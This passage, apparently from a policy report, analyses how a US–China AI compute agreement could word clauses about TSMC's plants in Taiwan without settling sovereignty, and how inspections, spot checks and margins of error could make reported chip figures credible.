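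Taiwan's title of "Non-Signatory Participant" in Pax Silica took longer to emerge. The Taipei Times reported that when a reporter asked in December 2025 whether Taiwan could become a full participant, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg asked for room "to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". The following month, the two sides signed their joint statement at talks in Washington, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

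Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) shows the title in use. Nine more signatories joined Pax Silica in the week of its June summit, while Taiwan sent a deputy minister of digital affairs and remained a non-signatory. According to the Stimson Center, American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later. The technique predates Pax Silica. When Washington announced a declaration on exports of armed drones, Taiwan issued its own statement of support, which the American Institute in Taiwan welcomed in *AIT Welcomes Taiwan's Statement of Support for Joint Declaration*.

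| Arrangement | Words used for Taiwan or its role | Beijing's part | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | "Separate Customs Territory" | Agreed, on condition that China entered first | None |
| APEC | "Chinese Taipei", an economy | Agreed, and joined at the same time | None |
| Pacific tuna commission | "Fishing entity" | Accepted the wording by joining | At sea, but between China and Taiwan only if Beijing opts in |
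| IAEA safeguards | "Taiwan, China", with "non-governmental" relations | Rejected inspections in 1972, tolerated them later | In Taiwan, by the agency |
| AIT–TECRO nuclear agreement | "The authorities represented by TECRO" | None | Relies on the IAEA's inspections |
| Pax Silica | "Non-Signatory Participant" | None | None |

There is no precedent for inspections in Taiwan under an agreement whose wording Beijing accepted in advance. The IAEA inspects there, but it began before Beijing was a member and continued over Beijing's objection. A compute agreement would therefore need either a new kind of arrangement or a text that did not require Beijing to consent to the inspections themselves.

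The three clauses that follow are illustrations, not proposals from any government, and the reactions to them are inferences from each government's stated positions.

### A clause that names facilities

> The Parties shall include in the count all advanced processors made at the facilities listed in the Annex. The Annex identifies each facility by name and geographic coordinates. The order and headings of the Annex have no legal significance.

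The INF agreements offer some support for this approach. The US agreement with the host countries required Washington to identify each site by place name and coordinates. A British minister told parliament that only the American facilities at two air bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth, would be open to inspection (Hansard, 1987).

A list like this could include Hsinchu, Nanjing and Phoenix without naming the country each is in. Beijing says it cannot accept agreements with "sovereign connotations", but coordinates have few such connotations. Washington could sign without changing its position on sovereignty, and Taipei could point out that the list gave Beijing no authority over the sites.

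The next sentence of the treaty is harder to word, because it has to say who arranges access. If "the Parties" do, Beijing gains a shared role in the task and with it a claim to authority over TSMC's plants. Taipei rejects that claim, and Washington could not sign such wording without implying that Beijing speaks for Taiwan. If "the United States" does, Beijing is agreeing that Washington should deal with Taipei about places Beijing calls Chinese. The clause above avoids saying who arranges access by requiring only that the chips be counted. A further sentence could make the United States responsible for supplying figures for certain facilities, without stating how it obtains them.

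The list would also go out of date as TSMC expanded in Taiwan, and if every addition needed a vote, Beijing could demand a concession on Taiwan each time. It would be safer to add any plant to the Annex automatically within 30 days of its passing a set output. Taipei might object, since it would want a say before Washington promised figures from a new site. The AIT–TECRO agreement could commit both offices to the same rule from the start.

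### A clause that follows the company

> Each Party shall permit the import, sale or installation of an advanced processor, in the area where it applies its customs law, only if the manufacturer has accepted the audit described in the Annex at every plant where it makes such processors.

Under this clause, Washington and Beijing would each promise to regulate buyers in its own market, and TSMC would accept the audit by contract to keep its customers. The treaty would not need to mention Taiwan, and the same rule would cover TSMC's plants in Arizona and Nanjing, as well as every Chinese manufacturer.

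Drafters should describe a class of manufacturer instead of naming TSMC, because customers could otherwise move orders to a company the agreement doesn't cover. After the Sophgo case, drafters would also want the audit to cover outside packaging companies.

Beijing would have less to object to here than under a list of facilities, if the auditors were private. Its remaining complaint would probably be that Washington could enforce the clause through its export rules, which Beijing regards as an improper extension of American law abroad. Beijing would also be accepting that a company in Hsinchu could consent to an audit without Beijing's approval, but companies routinely consent to audits on their own, and doing so implies nothing about who governs them.

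Taipei could find the clause harder to accept than its wording suggests. Two foreign governments would have set conditions for Taiwan's largest company by threatening to close their markets, without giving Taipei a vote. Taipei could still block the audits in practice, because TSMC needs official authorisation to disclose protected technology. If Taipei stated that it had authorised the audits under its own law, it would make its consent public without becoming a party to the treaty, much as it did with its separate statements on drones and Pax Silica.

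Washington would take the greatest economic risk. If Taipei stopped the audits during a quarrel, the clause would forbid American companies from importing the chips they depend on most. Washington would want the right to suspend the ban, but Beijing would see that right as a way to keep chips out of the count. They might compromise on a grace period of perhaps six months, during which imports could continue but every unaudited chip would count towards the importer's limit at the highest plausible estimate. This would give American companies a reason to want the audits restored.

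### A clause that disclaims any effect on sovereignty

> Nothing in this Agreement, and no act done under it, changes either Party's position on any question of sovereignty or provides a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim to territory.

Similar language has worked in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provides that nothing done while it is in force can support or deny a territorial claim, and it lets its consultative parties inspect one another's stations. The United States and China both belong to it. Antarctica is an easier case, though, because China claims no territory there and no local government has to admit the inspectors.

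A disclaimer limits what the rest of the agreement might imply but, unlike the first two clauses, provides no access and identifies no chips. The words "no act done under it" matter because, under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the parties' later practice can show what they agreed a treaty means. Without them, Beijing could cite ten years of reports that listed Hsinchu under "China", or Taipei's supporters could cite ten years of data that Beijing had accepted from an arrangement with Taipei.

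Beijing would object to the idea that sovereignty is a "question" at all, since it regards Taiwan as an internal matter. But the clause doesn't mention Taiwan, so Beijing could tell its public that the clause was about islands elsewhere. Beijing also accepted a similar disclaimer in the 1992 GATT terms, under which the treatment of Taiwan's delegates had no implications for sovereignty. Washington should find the clause easy to accept, because it repeats the 1982 assurance that the American position on sovereignty had not changed.

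The clause protects only the positions of "either Party", and Taipei would not be a party. Taipei could ask AIT to put a matching sentence in its own agreement with Taiwan. It might also worry that the clause preserves Beijing's claim as well as Washington's neutrality, which it does, but an agreement without a disclaimer would preserve that claim too.

Differences in translation could reopen the argument over Taiwan's status. The English text of the 1979 communiqué says that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position, while the Chinese text uses a word closer to "recognises". Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, both language versions of a treaty normally have equal authority. Negotiators would need to agree on the disclaimer's wording in both languages, or choose which version prevails if they differ.

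If the two governments could not agree on a joint disclaimer, each could attach its own. The UN's record of the Vienna Convention includes several such declarations. Algeria and Kuwait declared when they joined that taking part did not mean they recognized Israel. Argentina declared that applying the convention to disputed territories did not imply that any state had abandoned its position on them. Beijing could declare that Taiwan is part of China, and Washington could restate its one-China policy. Each would have to tolerate the other's declaration, as they already tolerate each other's differing accounts of their summits.

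### How the documents could fit together

The company clause needs the fewest concessions on sovereignty, and the disclaimer would protect it against later argument. Together they could form the core of a US–China agreement that did not mention Taiwan. AIT and TECRO could sign a second agreement, using the 2014 language, to settle what auditors may see, which auditors Taipei may reject and what data may leave the island. Taipei would then authorise TSMC to cooperate.

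In 1987 the governments linked their documents openly. The American agreement with the hosts and the British notes both cited the INF Treaty and took effect on the same day. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* sent the hosts' agreement to the Senate with the treaty, for its information. The US–China text would do better not to cite the agreement with Taipei, because Beijing would not endorse that agreement in writing. It could instead require each party to supply audited production figures for the chips its companies buy, and let either suspend its obligations if the other stopped supplying them.

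The order of signing would matter. If AIT and TECRO signed first, Taipei would have shaped the terms before Washington promised anything to Beijing. But Beijing would then know exactly which arrangement the figures came from, and it might demand that Washington cancel or rename it. If Washington and Beijing signed first, Taipei would face the settled bargain it most fears. The two texts could instead be negotiated separately and published on the same day, with the US–China agreement taking effect only once the first audited figures had arrived.

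Beijing would almost certainly denounce the second agreement, so the text could say that neither a public protest nor Washington's reply counts as a breach. But no wording could make Beijing sign. It accepted Taiwan's names in APEC and the WTO when it was entering those bodies itself, and in the WTO it secured the right to join before Taiwan. For chips it would probably want something comparable, such as easier access to the processors that Washington restricts, or the American statement opposing Taiwan's independence that it sought in 2026. Such a statement would undo the neutrality that the clauses were meant to protect.

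## Would Beijing believe the results, and would access last?

Taipei would almost certainly insist on keeping Chinese officials out of TSMC's fabs, so Beijing would have to rely on figures collected by others. Even an agreement that avoided every dispute over sovereignty would be worth little to Beijing if it did not believe those figures or stopped receiving them at the first serious quarrel over Taiwan.

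### Why a report from Washington is weak evidence

American companies buy most of TSMC's AI processors, so Washington would gain by understating the total. It would send Beijing the same reassuring report whether it was complying or cheating, so the report alone should not change Beijing's mind.

Suppose Beijing starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Washington understates production. If nobody can check the report, Beijing should still think so after reading it. Now suppose an independent check would expose a false report half the time, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Washington is cheating falls to

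(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

If the check would expose a false report 90% of the time, the chance that the report is false falls to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but whatever Beijing's initial suspicion, how much the report persuades it depends on how likely a false one is to be exposed. Exposure would be possible even under US-only monitoring, because TSMC employees, Taiwanese officials and the American monitors would all know the true figure, and any of them might talk. Beijing could also believe a report that the United States had gone over its limit, since Washington would have no reason to invent one.

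Beijing has been wary of American findings before. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the UN Security Council, and China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, urged in response that UN inspections continue. The inspectors found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded and then found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

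Beijing would not necessarily find an international body more persuasive. Washington discounted UN inspectors' findings on Iraq in 2003. Beijing did much the same in April 2021, when it voted against suspending Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, although the organisation's investigators had concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons.

The nuclear record is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, although they faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Washington and Moscow sent their own inspectors and used their own satellites. The IAEA uses international inspectors, but national intelligence agencies give them tips about suspicious sites. Both systems let a suspicious government add its own information. An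 earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones.

### What could make the figures more believable

Beijing's own intelligence could catch a large lie about chip production but probably not a small one. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates sales from company accounts, prices and media reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. An analyst who put production at between 7 million and 14 million processors would know that a report of 4 million was false, but could not detect a report that left out 5% of production.

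Chinese intelligence could do better by concentrating on advanced packaging. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's capacity for TSMC's main packaging method in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. An informant at a packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI processors, while one at a fab would see mostly other chips. But quoting an informant would endanger that person and confirm Taipei's fears of espionage. International inspectors could follow up a tip without revealing its source. If only the US monitored TSMC, Beijing would have to give the tip to the government it suspected.

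Spot checks abroad would need no informant. Inspectors could pick processors at random in ports, server factories and data centres, then ask whether their serial numbers were included in the reported total. A neutral body could hold the full list and answer only yes or no, so that Beijing never saw customers' orders. If 5% of processors were missing from the list and mixed in with the rest, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be

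1 − 0.95ⁿ

A sample of 60 would find an unlisted processor about 95% of the time, and a sample of 90 about 99% of the time. The method would fail if the unlisted processors went to secret sites that nobody sampled.

Customs records could show that something had gone missing, though often late. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference it described as consistent with smuggling. Criminal investigations can be even slower. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors brought charges in August 2025 over alleged exports to China that had begun in October 2022.

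If Beijing had a right to question the figures, a false report would be harder to sustain. Beijing could ask, for instance, how much a packaging plant took in and put out in a given month. If Washington had lied about the total, it would have to invent answers consistent with one another and with anything Beijing already knew. The right would be useful only if answers were due by a deadline. Scher and colleagues propose that a government acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

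Beijing could also help choose the inspectors. It might nominate engineers from countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and Switzerland, and Washington and Taipei could each strike out names. None would be PRC nationals, so none would need a permit under the Cross-Strait Act, and Beijing could not say that Washington had picked them all. Taipei would worry that some might secretly work for Chinese intelligence. It could pair each of them with an inspector Washington had nominated, and require them to leave their notes in Taiwan. Cameras or counting devices that both governments had tested might reduce the need to trust the inspectors.

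### A dispute over 5% of output

Suppose TSMC makes ten million AI processors in a year, but the total reported to Beijing is 9.5 million. An informant then tells Beijing that the total is 5% short. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI processors it makes with Google, with the combined computing power of two million Nvidia H100s. If the missing 500,000 processors were as powerful as those, they would equal 1.25 million H100s. That is about as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

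The times in this table are rough estimates and assume that nobody refuses to cooperate:

| Arrangement | Who can demand a check | Who can refuse | What Beijing learns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectors | Beijing, through the inspectorate | Washington by veto, Taipei at the door | Whether the plants' records balance | Two to three months |
| US-only monitoring | Only Washington, though Beijing can ask it to | Washington and Taipei | Whether Washington stands by its figure | A few weeks |
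| Counting outside Taiwan | Beijing, by asking each country that holds records | Each of those countries | That 5% is too small to confirm or rule out | Three to six months |

With international inspectors, Beijing might already have much of the evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give Washington and Beijing all its information, unfiltered. Taipei would probably not open TSMC's records on those terms, so an inspectorate for chips would have to withhold some details. If Washington's explanation did not satisfy Beijing, Beijing could request a challenge inspection. The draft requires access within 24 hours of approval, but Washington could veto the inspection, and since Taiwan would not be a party, the deadline would bind Taipei only if Taipei had separately agreed to it. Inspectors already stationed at the plant could repeat their routine checks without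 being subject to the veto.

US-only monitoring would probably produce the quickest answer, but also the least convincing. Beijing could believe a correction to the total from Washington, because it would count against the United States, but it would learn little if Washington confirmed the total. It could then ask to sample serial numbers in American data centres, but Washington could refuse that too.

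Outside Taiwan, Beijing would have to ask Seoul to recheck memory sales, and Mexico and the United States to recheck imports. Even the more accurate version of the earlier worked example had an error of 600,000 processors, so an honest recount might not resolve Beijing's suspicion unless a spot check found an unlisted processor.

Wasil and colleagues want verification to reveal a breach before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage. Detection within two or three months might be soon enough if the missing processors still had to reach a data centre and go into service. A recount that started only after the annual report might be too late for chips TSMC had made the previous January.

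### If Taipei withdraws consent

Taipei might stop inspections after a party that campaigned against them wins an election, or after a Chinese military exercise around the island. It could do so without having to withdraw from a treaty, by cancelling the inspectors' visas and revoking TSMC's permission to cooperate, perhaps on the same day.

If TSMC made ten million processors a year, it would make about 830,000 in each month that inspectors were away. They could examine its records when they returned, but they would not have watched those records being made. The IAEA had this problem in Iran. In February 2021 Iran restricted inspections but let the agency's cameras keep running, on condition that Iran kept the recordings for the time being. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency later reported that it could no longer establish how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium,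 Iran had made in the meantime. Cameras that kept running at TSMC, with a neutral party holding the recordings in Taiwan, would help inspectors account for the processors made during a short absence.

A suspicious government may also assume the worst about a period it could not observe. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By then American intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Beijing could make a similar mistake about American chips.

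If Taipei ended access to TSMC under US-only monitoring, Beijing would probably respond by suspending American visits to Chinese fabs. Washington could object that the decision was Taipei's, and that Beijing had provoked it if a Chinese military exercise came first, but the United States would still have stopped supplying what it had promised. Something similar happened under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States stopped sharing its half-yearly data the next month and stopped notifying Russia about missile movements in June. American officials still judged that Russia had probably stayed within its warhead limit that year, partly because they had their own intelligence. Beijing would find it harder to estimate what TSMC was making.

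Beijing might bar inspectors from its own fabs in a crisis even if Taipei still let them into TSMC's. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military meetings. Climate talks resumed that November, but the two governments did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Inspections under a binding agreement might be harder to stop than talks, but this record suggests Beijing would at least consider stopping them.

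International inspections could fail in a more dangerous way. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires untracked plants to stop making AI chips. If that rule applied to Taiwan, Taipei could halt most of the American supply of these chips by expelling the inspectors. Beijing might cause the same halt by holding a military exercise alarming enough to make Taipei expel them. The draft requires 12 months' notice for withdrawal, but this would not help, because Taipei would not be a party and Beijing would not have to withdraw. International inspectors could remain at the fabs on the mainland, but Beijing would have a strong argument for suspending their visits until inspections in Taiwan resumed.

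Counting chips outside Taiwan is a useful fallback because Taipei's withdrawal would hardly affect it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers a precedent. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, the American and Soviet leaders, agreed that the UN would confirm the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships, and Americans counted all 42 that Moscow had declared. The count missed the roughly 100 smaller nuclear warheads that had also been in Cuba, because Washington did not know about them. An outside count of chips could likewise keep an agreement going but miss processors that nobody had declared.

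### If Beijing demands entry as the sovereign

Beijing could accept an arrangement for years and then announce that inspectors in Taiwan needed its permission, or that Chinese officials had to accompany them. Taipei would refuse, and Washington could not support the demand without abandoning its position that Taiwan's status is unsettled. The inspections could continue if Beijing only repeated its claim in public, but they would be in danger if it made its own cooperation depend on its officials being let in.

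Under the international arrangement, Beijing could use its vetoes to obstruct the inspectorate's budget, the appointment of its next director-general and any change to its work in Taiwan. It would have no such power over American monitors. If chips were counted outside Taiwan, Beijing would have no inspection to join, but it might claim that chips leaving the island needed clearance from Chinese customs. Most advanced chips leave by air, so Beijing would have to stop aircraft to enforce that claim, which would cause a far more serious crisis than a dispute over chip figures.

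In return for letting Americans into fabs in Shanghai, Beijing could insist that Chinese officials enter TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu. Washington could offer a visit to TSMC's site in Phoenix instead. If Beijing then closed its own fabs to inspectors, Washington would probably stop sending figures about TSMC. In the invented example, Beijing would lose information on ten million processors, and Washington would lose information on one million. That should discourage Beijing from pressing its demand, unless it had thought the figures were false all along and so would lose little by ending the exchange.

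Beijing has let American inspectors examine Chinese companies when refusing would clearly have hurt those companies. For more than a decade it kept the American audit regulator from seeing the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in the United States, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In August 2022, when about 200 companies were at risk of removal from American stock exchanges, it agreed to let the regulator see the papers in Hong Kong. That October Washington announced that it would restrict Chinese companies if Beijing spent 60 days blocking checks on how they used American technology. Beijing allowed more checks, and in December Washington took about 25 companies off a warning list. A compute agreement could set a similar penalty for closing a fab to inspectors, such as the loss of licences for American processors. But there were few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 in late 2026,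 so the threat might not have worried Beijing much.

### How much error a limit can tolerate

On one view, any gap at TSMC defeats the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the amount of training their agreement bans. At the same efficiency, 500,000 H100s would take about half an hour. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. A hidden stock of chips would therefore become more dangerous over time, even if nobody added to it.

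An agreement that limits each side's total computing power, without banning particular training runs, could tolerate a known margin of error. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, it grows by 5% in less than three weeks. If Beijing's main concern is falling further behind the United States, a 5% undercount would matter much less than having no limit.

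Nuclear inspectors already work with errors of this kind. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. The agency still safeguards such plants, adding cameras, seals and frequent visits to compensate for measurement error.

Other checks might also expose hidden chips. If their owners mixed them with declared chips, inspectors would probably find some by sampling serial numbers. If the chips were in secret data centres, intelligence agencies might find the buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100s or more when nobody is hiding them, but that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out. Hiding 500,000 H100s in groups of 10,000 would take 50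 sites. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found would be about 92%.

An agreement would also start with gaps in its account of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips already sold, also about 5%, might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of sales records and other sources. If an error of that size defeats any agreement, even perfect access to TSMC would not solve the problem. The argument that such an error is too large is convincing for a ban on dangerous training, since one undeclared cluster could be enough to carry out that training, but not for a limit meant to keep the two countries roughly in balance.

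Negotiators would have to know the margin, however, and errors in the same direction add up. If honest mistakes of up to 500,000 processors a year were independent, some would cancel, and the error after five years would be about 1.1 million. If someone deliberately left out 500,000 every year, the hidden stock would reach 2.5 million. Negotiators would therefore need to check the figures for a consistent bias, for example by comparing several years of TSMC's reported yields with those of the same chips made in Arizona.

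They could also subtract the margin of error from the limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar test for data centres, whose operators would have to show that too little unverified computing time remained for a breach. Suppose the United States may acquire ten million processors a year, all from TSMC. With inspectors in the fabs and an error of 1%, American companies could take 9.9 million. With an outside count and an error of 1.1 million, they could take 8.9 million. Beijing would have to believe only that the error was no larger than stated, not that the total was exact. Washington would have a reason to seek better access in Taiwan, because it would let American companies acquire another million processors a year.
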